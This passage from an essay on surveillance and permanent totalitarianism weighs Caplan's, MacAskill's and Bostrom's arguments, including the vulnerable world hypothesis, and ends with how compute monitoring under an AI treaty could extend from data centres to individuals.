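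In the halving case, old equipment that becomes useless after ten years could still have a permanent effect if it helps somebody through the dangerous early period. Almost nine-tenths of the total risk falls in the first three stages, which last 70 years. Suppose that inherited cameras and databases reduce the first-stage risk from 20% to 10% and are useless afterwards, while the later risks stay at 5%, 2.5% and so on. The chance of permanent rule rises from 72% to 81%.

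MacAskill himself gives a reason to think that surveillance would eventually become unnecessary. Most of the beings in such a future may be AI systems whose makers choose their preferences, and rulers may be able to choose the preferences of human children as well. A ruler who is certain that nobody will rebel doesn't need to watch anyone. Surveillance would then be most useful while rulers still had to deal with people they hadn't designed. Caplan made a related point in 2008 about drugs and genetic engineering that could make a population docile.

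Caplan sees other countries as a further obstacle. If a dictatorship stays open to the world, its future leaders learn that people elsewhere are richer and happier, and they lose faith. If it closes itself off, it stops learning and falls behind its rivals. He therefore thinks the great political danger is world government, because there would be no other countries to compare it with or for it to fall behind. AI might weaken this dilemma, since AI systems could study foreign science while human officials stayed ignorant of how foreigners live. MacAskill adds that a dictatorship could survive alongside rivals if technology made defence much easier than attack.

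In a 2008 Econlib post, Caplan repeated his estimate of a 5% chance that a world totalitarian government will emerge within a thousand years and last for a thousand or more. He admits that the estimate involves guesswork, and he made it long before current AI existed.

A regime can do terrible harm without lasting long. 80,000 Hours' *Risks of stable totalitarianism* notes that the Khmer Rouge ruled Cambodia for four years and murdered about a quarter of its people. If the first three premises hold, surveillance is dangerous even if permanent rule is impossible.

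### The case for more surveillance

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom gives a reason to build comprehensive surveillance. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed), and none has been black, meaning a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. Nuclear weapons need several kilograms of material that is very hard to make. If they had needed only a piece of glass, some metal and a battery, anyone could have destroyed a city, and no government could have kept the method secret for long.

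Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps developing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves the "semi-anarchic default condition". In this condition, states can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from committing crimes, the world can't reliably solve global coordination problems, and people's motives vary so widely that a few would cause mass destruction even at great cost to themselves. Bostrom defines devastation as something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a halving of world output for more than a decade.

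If a single person could cause such a disaster, police would have to prevent the act, because punishing it afterwards would be pointless. Bostrom argues that a general defence would require surveillance of everyone in real time, and that in some cases it would have to be in place before anyone invents the dangerous technology. Deleting records and keeping databases separate protects people from a bad government, but on this view it could also make it harder to stop a mass murderer.

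The surveillance would have to be almost perfect. If one person in 10 million wanted to use such a weapon, that would be 800 people worldwide. A system that stopped 99% of them would miss eight. To bring the expected number below 0.1, it would have to stop about 99.99%. Today's camera networks fall far short of this, and a license plate reader can't detect what someone is mixing in a kitchen. Bostrom's argument therefore supports a system far beyond any now in use, and gives little reason to buy more of the equipment cities already have.

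Bostrom describes a surveillance system in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" that transmits sound and video. *Total Surveillance may be necessary to save humanity*, an article reposted to a mailing list, reports his estimate that tags at $140 each would cost less than 1% of world output. *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis (Nick Bostrom's new paper)*, a forum discussion, treats the tag as an extreme hypothetical and not a recommendation. Bostrom also discusses narrower measures. For example, governments could guard against engineered diseases by licensing laboratories, checking their staff, and leaving DNA synthesis to a few closely monitored companies.

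He says it is an open question whether the hypothesis is true, but he thinks it unreasonable to be at all confident that it is false. In a passage quoted in a comment on *Enlightenment values in a vulnerable world*, he says the strength of this reason for surveillance is roughly proportional to the probability that the hypothesis is true.

The same reasoning can include the risk of tyranny. If a technology of this kind has a 10% chance of appearing, and comprehensive surveillance would reduce the chance that it causes disaster from 90% to 30%, surveillance lowers the overall risk of disaster by 6 percentage points. If permanent tyranny is as bad as the disaster, surveillance is worthwhile only if it raises the risk of tyranny by less than 6 points. If tyranny is ten times as bad, the limit is 0.6 points. People may disagree about surveillance only because they estimate these numbers differently,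 and nobody has good evidence for any of them.

Caplan warns that countries which unite against threats to humanity may find that "unification itself is the greater threat". Bostrom's paper considers the danger that nobody has enough power to prevent a catastrophe. A system strong enough to remove that danger would almost certainly be strong enough to create the one that concerns Caplan, in which somebody has too much power.

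### Monitoring machines instead of people

An international agreement to limit dangerous AI would also need monitoring, because each government would want proof that the others were complying. At present this need not involve watching people, because training the largest models takes tens of thousands of specialised chips in buildings that use as much electricity as a town. Inspectors could count the chips and check how operators use them, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium.

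MacAskill describes a more ambitious treaty that AGI itself would enforce. Two countries would build the treaty's terms into all their military and police AI, and each would examine the other's systems to confirm this. This would require understanding the internal workings of AI systems much better than anyone does now. Such a treaty could be just as hard to escape if its terms were bad.

Monitoring that begins with data centres could extend to individuals. If better methods halved the number of chips needed for a dangerous model every year, a project that needs 100,000 chips today would need about 100 in ten years, few enough to fit in an ordinary office. Inspectors would then have to know who owned small numbers of chips and how they were using them, which would mean keeping records on companies and eventually on individuals. *Stable totalitarianism* warns more generally that efforts against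 other global risks, including monitoring, could open new routes to totalitarianism. Negotiators could slow this expansion by limiting inspectors to chips, buildings and power supplies, and requiring a new treaty before inspectors could collect records on people. But if dangerous models could be developed in an office, that limit would protect privacy while preventing inspectors from detecting them.
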